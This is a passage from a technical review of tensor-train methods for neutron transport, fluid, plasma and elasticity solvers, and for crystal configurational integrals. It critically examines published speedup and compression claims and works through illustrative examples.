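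The largest speedup, 7,500-fold, also depends on using a much finer grid than k requires. PARTISN gave k = 1.027582 with 128 points per axis and 1.027607 with 512, a difference of 0.000025. The tensor-train result on the finest grid was off by 0.000034. PARTISN's coarsest grid therefore gave a slightly better k than the finest tensor-train run, using about 90 times as much computation, which still leaves the tensor-train method a large advantage. The finer grid mattered more for α, where PARTISN's values changed by 0.000083 and the tensor-train error on the finest grid was 0.000044.

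The number of energy groups also favored the new method. According to Truong and colleagues, such calculations at Los Alamos traditionally use 30 groups because the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of groups. PARTISN therefore needed more than eight times as much computation with 256 groups as it would have with 30.

The memory savings are easier to defend. The tensor train stored the entire flux in about one megabyte on all three grids. PARTISN stores only the flux averaged over directions, and even that took 275 gigabytes on the finest grid. The train hardly grew on finer grids because the flux in a uniform cube is smooth, so extra points add little information. Real reactors combine fuel, coolant and structural materials, and the flux can change sharply where they meet.

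Low-rank methods for criticality calculations had already appeared elsewhere, including one that Kusch, Whewell, McClarren and Frank published in 2022. The Los Alamos paper by Truong and colleagues cites that method and went further by compressing position, direction and energy together and testing the result against a production code.

### The yottabyte figure

The paper appeared in the *Journal of Computational Physics* in 2024, and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced it that May in *Tensor network approach achieves record yottabyte compression solving neutron transport equations*. A yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes, or a trillion terabytes, far more than all the computers in the world can store.

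The matrix H, which represents the left side of the transport equation, has 4.4 trillion rows and as many columns on the finest grid. Storing every entry would take 131,072 zettabytes by the paper's count. The paper's compression ratio implies that the tensor-train version takes about 0.4 megabytes.

The 130 yottabytes is the space H would take if every entry were stored, including the zeros. Each equation in the discretized system connects the flux at one grid point with the flux at seven of its neighbors, for the same direction and energy, so a row of H has at most eight nonzero entries. About two in every trillion entries of the matrix are nonzero, and storing only their values would take about 280 terabytes. Even that is unnecessary, because the material is the same throughout the cube and the same few coefficients recur at every point. PARTISN computes them as needed and never builds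 the matrix. The exabyte figure for the group's factorization on the Summit supercomputer had also included zeros.

H also grows with the grid, becoming 64 times larger each time the number of points per axis doubles. With 1,024 points per axis, the same cube would have yielded a compression of more than 8,000 yottabytes, although the physical problem would have been no harder and k would barely have changed.

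Further down, the laboratory's release separates the two quantities correctly: the method compressed terabytes of neutron flux to megabytes, and it gave access to a small representation of a yottabyte-sized operator. The flux is the result someone might want to store. A compact operator can be useful because some algorithms need the matrix itself and cannot work with PARTISN's sweeps. Truong and colleagues suggest using the operator to calculate several values of k and their fluxes at once, but they did not try this.

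### Neutrons that change with time

Both k and α describe how a system behaves in the long run. To follow a pulse of neutrons as it spreads and slows down, a program has to calculate how the flux changes from moment to moment. Adak, Vuchkov and colleagues (2026) developed a solver that does this in *A hybrid TT/QTT discontinuous Galerkin method with fixed-matrix upwinding*. Boian Alexandrov is again the last author, though he and his coauthors now work outside the laboratory.

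The method divides the cube into cells and describes the flux in each cell by averages and slopes. Two neighboring cells can give different values at their shared face. The method uses the value from the side the neutrons come from, a rule known as upwinding, which keeps the calculation stable. This is the left value L for neutrons moving right and the right value R for neutrons moving left. A program that treats each case separately needs different matrices for different directions.

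Adak and colleagues avoid this by writing the rule as a single formula. If μ is the component of the direction along the axis, the flow through the face is

μ (L + R)/2 + |μ| (L − R)/2.

For μ = 1 this equals L, and for μ = −1 it equals −R, as the rule requires. Only the first part changes sign with the direction. The streaming operator along an axis therefore becomes μC + |μ|D, where the matrices C and D are the same for all directions, energies and axes. Six Kronecker products, two for each axis, now describe all the streaming.

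This simple structure allowed the team to prove a limit on the operator's TT ranks. For a uniform material on a regular grid, the operator for one time step has a TT rank of at most 12 in all their examples, regardless of the number of cells, directions or energy groups. The ranks of the flux have no such limit. They depend on the initial state, the sources and the time, and they determine much of the computational work.

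The format also differs slightly from the one used in 2024. It splits only the three position indices into binary digits and leaves the direction and energy indices whole. Storage therefore grows slowly with the number of cells but still increases with the number of directions and energy groups.

The paper's largest compression comes from a test in which the researchers chose a solution in advance, calculated the neutron source that would produce it, and checked whether the program recovered the solution from that source. This is a standard way to find mistakes in a solver. The error shrank with the time step, as it should. The final state took 13 kilobytes, compared with 35 terabytes for the full array, a factor of about 2.7 billion.

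The researchers deliberately chose a separable solution, meaning a product of functions of one variable each. The full array has 512 × 512 × 512 × 128 × 256 entries, but the product needs only 512 + 512 + 512 + 128 + 256 = 1,920 numbers, which take about 15 kilobytes even without splitting the indices into binary digits. The test verifies the program, but the compression follows from the choice of solution, as the researchers point out.

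Simulations of neutron bursts are more informative because position, direction and energy become coupled as the neutrons spread. These runs had 16 energy groups, 128 directions and about half a billion unknowns. An array that size takes up about four gigabytes, so the team could also calculate uncompressed solutions as a check.

For the bursts, the researchers mainly used a method they call TT-BUG (for "basis update and Galerkin") instead of AMEn. AMEn solves the complete system of equations at every time step. TT-BUG advances one core at a time, adding components when the existing ones cannot represent the changed flux and dropping those that no longer matter. At similar errors in the flux averaged over directions, selected TT-BUG runs were 15 to 20 times as fast as AMEn.

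The team also compared TT-BUG with OpenSn, a transport code that works on the full grid. For a burst in which the scattering depended on the angle, TT-BUG took 14.3 seconds on one processor and OpenSn took 716 seconds on 24. TT-BUG was 50 times as fast and used about a 1,200th of the processor time.

Adak and colleagues caution that the ratio applies only to these configurations, because the two codes divide space differently and the runs were not set up to reach the same error. A less accurate OpenSn run might have needed much less computation. The comparison with AMEn is stronger because the errors were similar. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not proved that their modified TT-BUG converges or established how its tolerance relates to the final error. The program stops repeating a time step when the result changes little, but a small change does not guarantee that the result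 satisfies the equations accurately.

All the examples in the paper use a cube of one uniform material, as did the Jezebel test two years earlier. This uniformity keeps the list of Kronecker products short. If the material varied from place to place, the cross sections would need their own position factors, and a complicated arrangement could require many more terms. Adak and colleagues warn that even refining the grid in one region can make the representation more complex. In 2024 the laboratory named problems with several materials, and with spherical and cylindrical coordinates, as its next goals.

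Tensor trains may be most useful when engineers need to solve the equation many times, for example to learn how an uncertain cross section affects the result. Shang, Guo and Peng (2026), working at universities in Hong Kong and Texas, developed a method for this purpose in *Incremental Tensor-Train Compression from Streaming TT-Formatted Data*. The method merges the compressed solutions for a series of materials or sources into one train without unpacking them, keeping only what each new solution adds. It then uses this train to build a smaller model that can solve further cases with less computation than the original solver. They tested it on radiative transfer, the closely related equation for photons.

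## Fluids, plasmas and elastic solids, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the Los Alamos group also built tensor-train solvers for gases, water, plasmas, electromagnetic waves and elastic solids with curved surfaces. The equations for gases, water and plasmas are nonlinear, meaning that the unknown quantities multiply one another. The neutron transport equation, by contrast, is linear, and its operator stays the same throughout a calculation, so each application multiplies the rank of the flux by at most a fixed factor.

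### Multiplying two trains

A moving gas carries its own momentum, so its equations contain terms such as ρu², where ρ is the density and u the velocity. To multiply two tensor trains entry by entry, a program replaces each pair of matching matrices with their Kronecker product, which multiplies the trains' ranks. Two trains of rank 10 produce a train of rank 100, and three produce a train of rank 1,000. The program therefore has to round after almost every product, and the time this takes grows roughly with the cube of the rank.

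Much of the rank added by multiplying tensor trains is often unnecessary. *Tensor-Train WENO Scheme for Compressible Flows* (Danis, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test in which the density and each velocity component equal 1 plus a small sine or cosine wave, which gives each of them rank 3. The momentum ρu formally has rank 9, but its exact rank is 5 because a product of two such waves is a short sum of waves. The energy contains products of three factors, with a formal rank of 27 and an exact rank of 7. Rounding can recover these lower ranks, but it cannot help when the product really has more structure than its factors.

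If the rounding tolerance is too loose, the solver loses accuracy, and if it is too strict, the tensor train also stores numerical noise, which has no low-rank structure. Danis and colleagues tie the tolerance to the grid spacing, but their formula contains a constant that they set separately for each problem.

A solver has to divide the momentum by the density to get the velocity, but there is no direct formula for dividing one tensor train by another, or for taking square roots or maxima. The group therefore computes these terms by cross interpolation.

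### What WENO does at a shock

A shock wave is a jump in density, pressure and velocity that is much thinner than a grid cell. To compute how a gas changes over time, a solver estimates how much mass, momentum and energy flow between neighboring grid points, usually by fitting polynomials to the values at those points. A polynomial fitted across a jump overshoots, and the overshoot can grow into ripples that ruin the calculation.

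The weighted essentially non-oscillatory (WENO) scheme, which dates from the 1990s, blends three estimates, each made from three of five neighboring values. Suppose the five values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the solver needs the value halfway between the third and the fourth. The first three values and the middle three each give an estimate of 1. The last three give 7/6, because the fitted curve rises above 1 before it falls. The best weights in smooth flow are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Here they would give 1.05, which is higher than any of the five values.

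WENO divides each of these weights by (β + ε)² and rescales them to sum to one. The number β measures how unevenly the three values change, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, β is 0 for the first two groups and 4/3 for the last. With ε = 0.0001, the last estimate receives a weight of about two billionths, and the blend is 1 to nine decimal places. Where the flow is smooth, the weights are close to their best values.

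An ordinary WENO routine can do this calculation at any point from the five values around it. In the tensor-train version, cross interpolation calls such a routine at selected points and builds a new train from the results. Danis and colleagues interpolate the resulting flow rather than the weights, because the quantities used to compute the weights vary enormously across a shock, while the flow stays close to its neighboring values. Each direction requires ten interpolations, two for each of the five equations, so a time step with three directions and three stages requires 90.

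### Smooth flows and slanted shocks

On smooth flows the solver kept the fifth-order accuracy of ordinary WENO, which means that halving the grid spacing divided the error by about 32. The speedups in this table are relative to the team's own full-grid code, with both programs running serially:

| Test | Density varies along | Rank of the density | Speedup | Compression of the density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
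| Drifting vortex | two axes | low at one link, 1 at the other | 102 | about 10,000 |
| Sine waves | three axes | 3 | 35 | about 10,000 |
| Shock tube | one axis | 1 | over 1,000 | over 100,000 |
| Shock meeting a wall at an angle | two axes | about 140 at the start, then higher | not given | not given |
| Two fluids mixing under gravity | two axes | grows during the run | not given | not given |

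The thousandfold speedup comes from a one-dimensional problem on a grid with 640 points along each of three axes. A full-grid code computes the same 640 values 409,600 times, a repetition that an ordinary one-dimensional program would also avoid. The full-grid code could not handle a grid that fine, so the team extrapolated its running time from grids with up to 160 points per axis.

The vortex is a two-dimensional problem solved on a three-dimensional grid with 320 points per axis. An ordinary two-dimensional program would need about a 320th of the work of the full grid, a larger saving than the tensor train achieved. The sine waves are a better guide to the tensor train's savings because they vary along all three axes. A looser tolerance raised the speedup for the sine waves from 35 to almost 65, but on the finest grid the energy then converged at only fourth order.

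Shocks do not always raise the rank. In the shock tube the jump is parallel to a side of the grid, so it falls at the same place in every row, as on the left here. On the right, the shock leans at 45 degrees:

```
upright        slanted
1 1 0 0        1 0 0 0
1 1 0 0        1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0        1 1 1 0
1 1 0 0        1 1 1 1
```

The left matrix has rank 1. The right one has rank 4 because no row is a linear combination of the others, and a matrix of this kind with 1,000 rows would have rank 1,000. Refining the grid therefore increases the rank, whereas for a smooth function the rank hardly changes.

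In the fourth test in the table, double Mach reflection, a shock moving at ten times the speed of sound meets a wall at an angle of 60 degrees. The jump shifts by 0.58 of a cell from one row to the next, so it is in a new place in about 58 of every 100 rows, which gives a starting rank of about 69 with 120 rows and about 139 with 240. In the plane of the flow, the coarser grid has 480 × 120 = 57,600 values, while a train of rank 69 needs 69 × (480 + 120) = 41,400 numbers. Most of the remaining saving comes from the third axis, along which nothing changes.

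Cross interpolation failed on the starting state, so the team had to build that state by summing one rank-1 tensor train for each row. The starting state would have rank 1 on a grid aligned with the shock, but that grid would not align with the wall, and the reflection creates shocks at other angles. The computed densities agreed very well with the full-grid solver's, so the method can handle such flows, but Danis and colleagues report no evidence that it handles them faster.

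The mixing fluids pose a similar problem because the boundary between them curls into ever finer shapes. WENO is already less accurate near a jump, so a looser tolerance would do no harm there. But the same tolerance applies to the whole flow, and loosening it would smear fine detail elsewhere. The team suggests dividing the flow into regions with separate tolerances but has not yet tried this.

### Waves in shallow water

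Ocean and weather modelers often test new methods on the shallow-water equations, which describe a thin layer of fluid on a rotating planet. The equations have only two space dimensions, so each unknown is a matrix at any given moment, and its tensor train is an ordinary low-rank factorization. Danis, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *High-order Tensor-Train Finite Volume Method for Shallow Water Equations*, compared WENO with upwind schemes, which use fixed weights. A program can apply fixed weights directly to the cores, without cross interpolation. These are the speedups on the finest grid:

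| Test | Upwind, third order | Upwind, fifth order | WENO, fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave along a coast | 73 | 83 | 14 |
| Wave in the open ocean | 64 | 79 | 12 |
| Coastal tide | 89 | 124 | 19 |
| Nonlinear test wave | 71 | 57 | 29 |

All four solutions are smooth, so they did not need WENO's protection against jumps, and the low speedups in the WENO column mainly reflect the computing time that cross interpolation takes. The upwind schemes had their largest speedups on the coastal tide, which varies along only one axis and therefore has rank 1.

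Only the last test is nonlinear. There the fifth-order upwind scheme lost its lead, because it calculates the flow at more points on each cell face and has to round larger trains. The solver also has to divide by the water depth h. If s is the fraction by which h falls short of the average depth H, then

1/h = (1 + s + s² + s³ + …)/H.

This series needs only multiplication and addition, and it converges quickly because the waves are tiny compared with the depth. A gas with strong shocks is harder to handle because its density can vary widely.

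Danis and colleagues wrote the solver in Matlab for convenience and compared it only with their own full-grid version. They leave open whether realistic ocean and atmospheric flows will allow large speedups without a loss of quality.

### Electromagnetic waves and plasmas

Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields are linear in a uniform material, so they do not have the problem of multiplying ranks. *The tensor-train mimetic finite difference method for three-dimensional Maxwell's wave propagation equations* (Vuchkov, Manzini and colleagues, 2023) presents a solver with second-order accuracy in time and space. *Space-Time Spectral Collocation Tensor Network Approach for Maxwell's Equations* (Adak, Chinomona and colleagues, 2025) treats time as another axis of the array and discretizes the whole period at once instead of advancing step by step.

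A plasma is a gas of charged particles that create the electromagnetic fields they move in. The Vlasov equation describes how many particles have each position and velocity, so its unknown depends on six variables besides time. The fields depend on this unknown and also multiply its derivative with respect to velocity, which makes the combined Vlasov–Maxwell system nonlinear.

*A Tensor-Train Discontinuous Galerkin Method for the Vlasov-Maxwell System* (Chinomona, Adak and colleagues, July 2026) tests a solver on standard problems with one position variable and two velocity variables. The solver matched the accuracy of the full-grid method, and compression exceeded a factor of 10,000 for weakly nonlinear cases. Compression was lower for the strongly nonlinear case, the two-stream instability. In this problem, two beams of particles pass through each other, and small differences in density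 create fields that slow some particles and speed up others. A plot of the particles by position and velocity rolls up into a spiral with ever thinner arms. These arms cross the grid at many angles, so they raise the rank much as a slanted shock does.

Researchers knew of this obstacle by 2014. *A semi-Lagrangian Vlasov solver in tensor train format* (2014), from outside the group, reports very good compression of a two-stream instability up to about time 20, after which the instability grows rapidly. The 2026 benchmarks also have three variables instead of six, which a full grid can still handle.

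### Curved solids on a straight grid

A tensor train needs a separate index for each direction, which a rectangular grid provides. An irregular mesh fitted to a curved object usually has no such indices, and forcing it into tensor-train form can raise the ranks sharply. Isogeometric analysis avoids this problem for some shapes. It represents both the shape and the solution with splines, the smooth piecewise polynomials that design software uses to describe curved surfaces. A spline map bends a box into the object, and the solver works on the box.

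On the box, every spline used for the solution is a product of three functions of one variable, so it has rank 1. The shape affects only the coefficients that describe how the map stretches and turns each small piece of the box. For a flat ring, the coordinates on the box can be the distance r from the center and the angle. The coefficients are then r for changes along the radius and 1/r for changes around the ring, and both have rank 1. A less regular map mixes the coordinates and needs higher ranks.

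Tran, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *A Tensor Train-Based Isogeometric Solver for Large-Scale 3D Poisson Problems*, applied this to the Poisson equation, which describes steady heat flow and electric potentials, among other things. The program works in four steps:

1. It evaluates the shape coefficients at selected points and builds a train for each by cross interpolation.
2. It uses the cores of these trains as weights in one-dimensional integrals, which replace the three-dimensional integrals of the ordinary method.
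3. It adds up the resulting operators, one for each of the nine pairs of directions, and rounds after each addition.
4. It solves the equations with AMEn, as the neutron solver does.

Halving the grid spacing divided the error by about 4 with linear splines and about 8 with quadratic ones, as theory predicts. The solutions in these two tests were easy to compress because the one on an L-shaped block did not depend on height, and the one on a ring depended only on the distance from the axis. The team also solved problems with up to about 500 million unknowns on six shapes, including a hemisphere and a quarter of a torus, and compression improved as the grids became finer.

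*Tensor-Train Isogeometric Analysis for Large-Scale Three-Dimensional Linear Elasticity* (Tran, Truong and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to solids that deform under load. The unknown has three components, the displacements along x, y and z, which affect one another because a block squeezed from above also bulges at the sides. The program needs a table of 9 by 9 shape coefficients, compared with 3 by 3 for the Poisson equation, and a fourth core for the three components.

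On a ring with a known solution, the error fell at the same third-order rate as with the full-grid method. The largest calculation, a hemispherical shell with an opening at the top, had 1.6 billion unknowns and ran on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. By the paper's formula, the ordinary matrix for this problem has about 375 nonzero entries per row, which would take up nearly 5 terabytes. Tran and colleagues measure compression against these nonzero entries alone, a fairer standard than the one used for the yottabyte figure for neutrons. The shell has no available exact solution, so the evidence for that calculation's accuracy comes mainly from the ring test.

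The full-grid solver was faster than the tensor-train solver on the smallest problems but slower on finer grids. It factorizes the whole matrix, which takes a lot of memory in three dimensions. Engineers usually solve very large problems with iterative methods that avoid this factorization, and the paper does not compare the tensor train with any of them.

The 2025 paper describes its method as suitable for general shapes, but all its examples are boxes bent into other forms. The elasticity paper more carefully limits its method to shapes that can be mapped from a box and have low ranks, and says it is not meant as a general replacement for irregular meshes. An engine block with many holes and branches would need several boxes joined together, which Tran and colleagues leave to future work. They also expect complicated shapes and mixed materials to raise the ranks.

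### Storage and running time

The speedup can be much smaller than the compression. The vortex simulation used a 10,000th of the memory but ran only 102 times as fast, and with 40 points per axis the two programs took about the same time. Compression measures only the tensor trains that the program stores, while the running time also depends on the larger trains that arise within each step, the rounding that shrinks them, and the points sampled in cross interpolation.

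Los Alamos research on heat transport by photons shows how much the relation between compression and speedup can vary. Gorodetsky, Mullen and colleagues (2025) lumped all frequencies of light together in *Thermal Radiation Transport with Tensor Trains* and reached compression of about 1,000 and speedups of up to about 60 on problems with many directions. Deshpande, Mullen and colleagues (2026) divided the light into frequency groups in *Multigroup Thermal Radiation Transport with Tensor Trains*. Their solver consistently compressed the solution more than 100 times, but the speedup they give for the whole range of tests is only "exceeding 2".

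Engineers who need many similar simulations can also save time by replacing the solver with a smaller model. In *Tensor-Train Operator Inference* (2025), Danis, Truong and colleagues build one from snapshots of earlier simulations. Operator inference describes each snapshot by the strengths of a few common patterns, then fits small matrices that predict how these strengths change over time. It needs only the snapshots, not the equations in the original code. The snapshots can be too large for the usual SVD, so the team converts them to tensor-train form and fits the matrices in that form. The resulting model can be unreliable for conditions that differ much from those in the snapshots.

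## The 2025 method for the configurational integral

The group had working tensor-train tools for integrals and equations before it applied THOR to atoms. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge* (2025), Dimiter Petsev, a professor of chemical and biological engineering there, heard about these tools from Boian Alexandrov and thought of the configurational integral as a test problem. The integral has three variables per atom, so a crystal of 256 atoms requires an integral over 768 variables.

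### What the integral determines

Atoms in a warm solid keep moving and pass through many arrangements. Statistical mechanics gives each arrangement q a probability proportional to its Boltzmann factor, exp(−βU(q)). Here U is the interatomic potential and β = 1/kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The configurational integral adds up these factors over all positions of all N atoms:

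Z = ∫ exp(−βU(q)) dq.

The partition function Q also takes the atoms' velocities into account:

Q = Z / (N! Λ³ᴺ).

Z is the only factor that is difficult to compute. The thermal wavelength Λ depends only on the temperature and the mass of an atom, because the integral over velocities has a simple exact solution. The factor N! appears because swapping two identical atoms does not produce a new state. *Physical Properties of Iron in the Inner Core* explains that the N! drops out for a crystal if one integrates only over arrangements in which every atom stays near its own site, because the atoms can then be distinguished by their sites.

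The free energy F, the energy E and the pressure P follow from these quantities:

F = −kT ln Q,  E = (3/2)NkT − ∂ ln Z/∂β,  P = kT ∂ ln Z/∂V.

The formula for E works because a small change in β changes each Boltzmann factor in proportion to its energy, so the slope of ln Z with respect to β is minus the average potential energy. Truong and colleagues approximate this slope, and the slope with respect to volume, by calculating ln Z at two nearby temperatures or volumes and shrinking the gap until the result converges. At a fixed pressure, the stable one of two crystal structures is the one with the lower Gibbs free energy, F + PV.

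In the simple case of one atom on a spring of stiffness s, the potential is U = ½sx² and the integral is Z = √(2πkT/s). The average potential energy is ½kT for any stiffness, a result called equipartition, but the free energy depends on s because a softer spring gives the atom more room.

### Simulations that avoid the integral

Physicists usually get the energy and pressure without calculating Z. Molecular dynamics (MD) computes the force on every atom and moves all the atoms a tiny step. It repeats this many thousands of times and averages the energy and pressure over the steps. Monte Carlo simulation instead proposes small random moves. It accepts every move that lowers the energy, and accepts a move that raises it by ΔU with probability exp(−βΔU). This rule uses only the difference in energy between two arrangements, so Z cancels. Grimm, Staat and Eaves write in *The Integral Decimation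 Method for Quantum Dynamics and Statistical Mechanics* that the usual reason for sampling is "to avoid integration altogether".

The free energy is harder to get this way because it is not an average over the arrangements a simulation visits. It depends on the total, Z, much as soundings from a boat give the average depth of a lake but not its area. Thermodynamic integration solves this by starting from a crystal whose free energy has a known formula. In the version due to Frenkel and Ladd, this is an Einstein crystal, in which a spring ties each atom to its site and the atoms do not affect one another. The simulation then uses a mixed potential, U_ref + λ(U − U_ref), and raises λ in steps from 0, the springs alone, to 1, the real crystal. *Phase diagram of softly repulsive systems* gives the formula:

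F = F_ref + ∫₀¹ ⟨U − U_ref⟩ dλ,

where the brackets stand for the average in the simulation at that λ.

The result is exact apart from statistical noise and the finite number of steps, and it includes all the effects of atoms not behaving like ideal springs. The technique requires a chain of simulations for each free energy, but it remains standard. *JANUS* (2026), which presents a neural sampler for disordered materials, uses it to put different crystal structures of nickel and chromium on a common free-energy scale.

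### A peak too narrow to find

On a full grid with n points per coordinate, Z would be a sum of n³ᴺ values. A tensor train could shorten this sum, as it did for the group's earlier integrals, but ordinary TT-cross interpolation tends to fail when the array comes from a crystal.

The Boltzmann factor is large only where every atom is close to its site. Suppose each of the 768 coordinates has an independent bell-shaped distribution and the grid extends five standard deviations to either side of the peak. At a typical random grid point, the Boltzmann factor is then about 10⁻¹³⁹⁰ times its peak value, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A search that starts from random entries therefore finds only zeros, and an approximation that is zero everywhere appears to fit perfectly.

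Truong and colleagues write that the search may never find the peak, and that the sampled lines may miss it if the grid does not line up with it. In their experience, standard TT-cross often produces trains with large errors or undesirably high ranks. But a crystal's peak is known to lie at the perfect lattice, so their method starts there instead of searching for it.

### One line of values for each coordinate

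The rank-one version has four steps:

1. Put every atom on its lattice site, where the energy has its minimum, U₀, and the Boltzmann factor has its peak, p = exp(−βU₀). Center the grid for each coordinate on this arrangement.
2. Move one coordinate through its n grid values while all the others stay fixed, and record the Boltzmann factors. Doing this for each coordinate gives 3N lines of values that all cross at the peak.
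3. Approximate any other entry of the tensor from these lines.
4. Add up each line with the weights of an ordinary integration rule, and multiply the results.

Step 3 uses the cross formula for a rank-one matrix, extended to 3N coordinates. With b₁, b₂ and so on for the lines, it is

B(i₁, i₂, …) ≈ b₁(i₁) b₂(i₂) ⋯ / p³ᴺ⁻¹.

The maximum-volume rule would choose the same crossing point, since the peak is the largest entry. For each line, let L be the integral of exp(−β(U − U₀)), the Boltzmann factor divided by its peak. Step 4 then gives

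Z ≈ exp(−βU₀) L₁ L₂ L₃ ⋯,

with one L for each of the 3N coordinates. L has the dimension of a length, and it measures roughly how far the atom can move along that line at the given temperature.

In a perfect crystal of one element, every atom can have the same surroundings, so three lines, for x, y and z, are enough. If the three directions are also equivalent, as in the face-centered cubic, body-centered cubic and diamond structures, a single line does for the entire crystal:

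Z ≈ exp(−βU₀) L³ᴺ.

With 100 grid points, the program evaluates the potential for 100 arrangements of the atoms, adds up 100 numbers, and raises the sum to the power 3N. It can work with ln Z = −βU₀ + 3N ln L, which avoids numbers too large or too small to store. In the paper, the researchers supply the crystal symmetries, since they choose the crystal structure and know which directions are equivalent. The University of New Mexico instead describes the custom interpolation as identifying the important symmetries.

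The logarithm also separates the pressure into two parts:

P ≈ −dU₀/dV + 3NkT d ln L/dV.

The first part comes from compressing a crystal whose atoms are at rest, and it requires no integral. It can be most of the pressure in a strongly compressed solid, so close agreement in the total pressure may be only weak evidence that L is accurate.

The paper's appendix proves that rank-one cross interpolation gives these formulas when all its lines pass through the peak. The proof does not show that the Boltzmann factor has rank one, nor does it bound the error. The formula is exact along the 3N lines, and its accuracy elsewhere depends on how little the coordinates influence one another.

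### A second point on the superdiagonal

Rank two requires a second crossing point. Truong and his coauthors take it from the superdiagonal, the set of entries whose indices are all equal. Moving along the superdiagonal shifts every coordinate by the same amount, which moves the whole crystal without changing the distances between its atoms. In a periodic crystal the energy stays the same, so the Boltzmann factor has the value p all along this line, which strictly makes it a ridge rather than a single peak. This uniform shift matters little for the thermodynamics of a large crystal. Alexandrov and Petsev (2026), in *TT-SCHA for Thermodynamics of Binary Alloys*, remove it from their later calculation and put its relative effect on the pressure at order 1/N.

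The two crossing points are the perfect lattice and the same lattice shifted by δ in every coordinate. At each link of the train, they define a matrix with two rows and two columns:

```
                           later coordinates
                           unshifted   shifted
earlier coords unshifted       p          s
earlier coords shifted         s′         p
```

For the entries s and s′, one part of the crystal has moved and the rest has not, which raises the energy. If the Boltzmann factor is steep enough, both entries are close to zero. The determinant is then about p², which the paper describes as close to the maximum volume in many cases.

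Each inner core now holds four lines of values instead of one. On each line, one coordinate varies while the earlier coordinates are all fixed at one of the two points and the later coordinates are all fixed at one of the two, which may be different. Multiplying the weighted sum of a core by the inverse of the small matrix at its link gives a 2 × 2 matrix, and Z is again the product along the chain. The scheme extends to rank r by taking r points on the superdiagonal.

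The steepness argument that justifies the second point neglects s, s′ and the lines that mix the two points, but any improvement over rank one has to come from these values. If they were exactly zero, the train would separate into two copies of the rank-one formula, one around each point. Z would double, and ln Z would grow by ln 2. Because ln 2 depends on neither temperature nor volume, the energy and pressure would be the same as at rank one. The size of the neglected values depends on δ, and the paper gives no rule for choosing δ.

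For cubic crystals, the paper also uses the same inner core and the same small matrix all along the train. This is correct for a ring of atoms that interact only with their nearest neighbors, because every link separates the ring in the same way, with one break at the link and another where the numbering starts. In three dimensions, symmetry alone does not seem to guarantee it. An early link separates a single coordinate from the rest, while a middle link separates the crystal's two halves, and shifting half a crystal changes the energy by a different amount than shifting one atom.

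### An illustration with two particles

The following example is not from the paper. It shows what rank one leaves out. Two particles move along separate lines, with displacements x and y from their sites. A spring of stiffness s ties each to its site, and another of stiffness c ties them to each other:

U = ½s(x² + y²) + ½c(x − y)².

With s = c = 1, this becomes U = x² + y² − xy. On the line y = 0, the energy is x² and the integral is √(πkT). The line x = 0 gives the same result, so the rank-one answer is πkT. The exact integral is 2πkT/√3 ≈ 1.155πkT, so the rank-one answer is √3/2 ≈ 0.866 of it.

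The missing part comes from the term −xy, which is zero on both lines. When both particles move in the same direction, the spring between them stretches less, so these arrangements have less energy than an estimate from the two lines alone would give. The rank-one approximation treats each particle as if the other were fixed in place.

The average potential energy is nevertheless exactly right. Both integrals are proportional to the temperature, so the factor of 0.866 between them does not affect the slope of ln Z, and both give an average energy of kT. A correct energy therefore does not show that the free energy is correct, and here the free energy is too high by 0.144kT. In a crystal with 768 coordinates made of 384 such pairs, the energy would still be exact, but Z would be too small by a factor of 10²⁴.

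Adding a second crossing point helps with one quantity and harms the other. This table is for kT = 1 and a second point at x = y = 1. The springs to the sites make the Boltzmann factor lower there than at the peak, unlike in a freely drifting crystal.

| | Exact | Rank one | Rank two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the exact integral | 1 | 0.866 | 0.907 |
| Error in the free energy | 0 | 0.144 | 0.098 |
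| Average potential energy | 1 | 1 | 0.970 |

Thermodynamic integration gives the correct free energy. It can start without the middle spring, where Z = 2πkT, and integrate that spring's average energy as its stiffness grows from 0 to 1. The free energy increases by exactly ½kT ln 3. Changing coordinates to x + y and x − y would also solve the problem, because the two motions are then independent and rank one is exact.

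If compression stiffens the springs s and c by the same percentage, their ratio stays at 0.866 and does not affect the pressure either. If one stiffens by a larger percentage than the other, the ratio changes with volume and the pressure is wrong.

Much of this carries over to any crystal whose atoms behave like masses on ideal springs. The exact Z depends on the determinant of the full stiffness matrix, while rank one uses only the product of the diagonal entries. By Hadamard's inequality, that product is never smaller than the determinant, so rank one can underestimate Z but not overestimate it. In a long chain of identical atoms joined by identical springs, the lines are identical but the atoms' motions are not independent, so the rank-one estimate is too small by a factor of 0.707 for every coordinate.

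### Einstein's model, the cell model and a formula from 2019

Treating each atom as if its neighbors were fixed is an old idea. In Einstein's model of a solid, every atom vibrates independently on an ideal spring. The cell model, or particle-in-cell model, replaces the spring with the real potential. One atom moves in three dimensions while all the others stay on their sites, so Z becomes a product of N integrals over three variables each. The rank-one formula also separates the x, y and z movements of each atom. Like the cell model, it uses the true energy curve even where that differs from a spring's.

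The cell model's record is therefore a fair guide to how well a rank-one approximation can work. Gannarelli, Alfè and Gillan tested the model on iron under the conditions of the Earth's inner core in *The particle-in-cell model for ab initio thermodynamics*, comparing it with calculations that include the correlated motion of the atoms. The thermal pressures agreed closely. The model's average vibration frequency was wrong, but by nearly the same factor at every volume, so the error had almost no effect on the pressure. It would affect the absolute free energy, as in the two-particle example.

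The model gave the wrong sign for the anharmonic part of the free energy, which comes from atoms departing from ideal spring behavior. The amount was small, about 15 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom at 6,000 K, or 3 percent of kT, so it did little harm in iron. Gannarelli and colleagues also object on practical grounds that the cell model ignores the forces on the other atoms when one atom is displaced, as the rank-one formula also does. Many programs that calculate the energy of such a crystal also give these forces, which are enough to work out the full spectrum of coupled vibrations.

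The formula with a single integral raised to the power 3N appeared six years before THOR, in *Solution to the key problem of statistical physics* (2019) by Ning, Gong and colleagues. They called L an "effective length" and their method the direct integral approach. They integrated the Boltzmann factor of one atom moving along one axis and raised the result to the power 3N, as Truong and his coauthors do at rank one. They tested the method on argon and on copper, using the same tight-binding potential for copper that the Los Alamos group later used. *Equation of state of rhenium under high temperatures and pressures* (2024) applied the approach to another metal. The preprint of the 2025 paper cites none of this work. The paper's own contributions are the connection to cross interpolation and a way to go beyond rank one.

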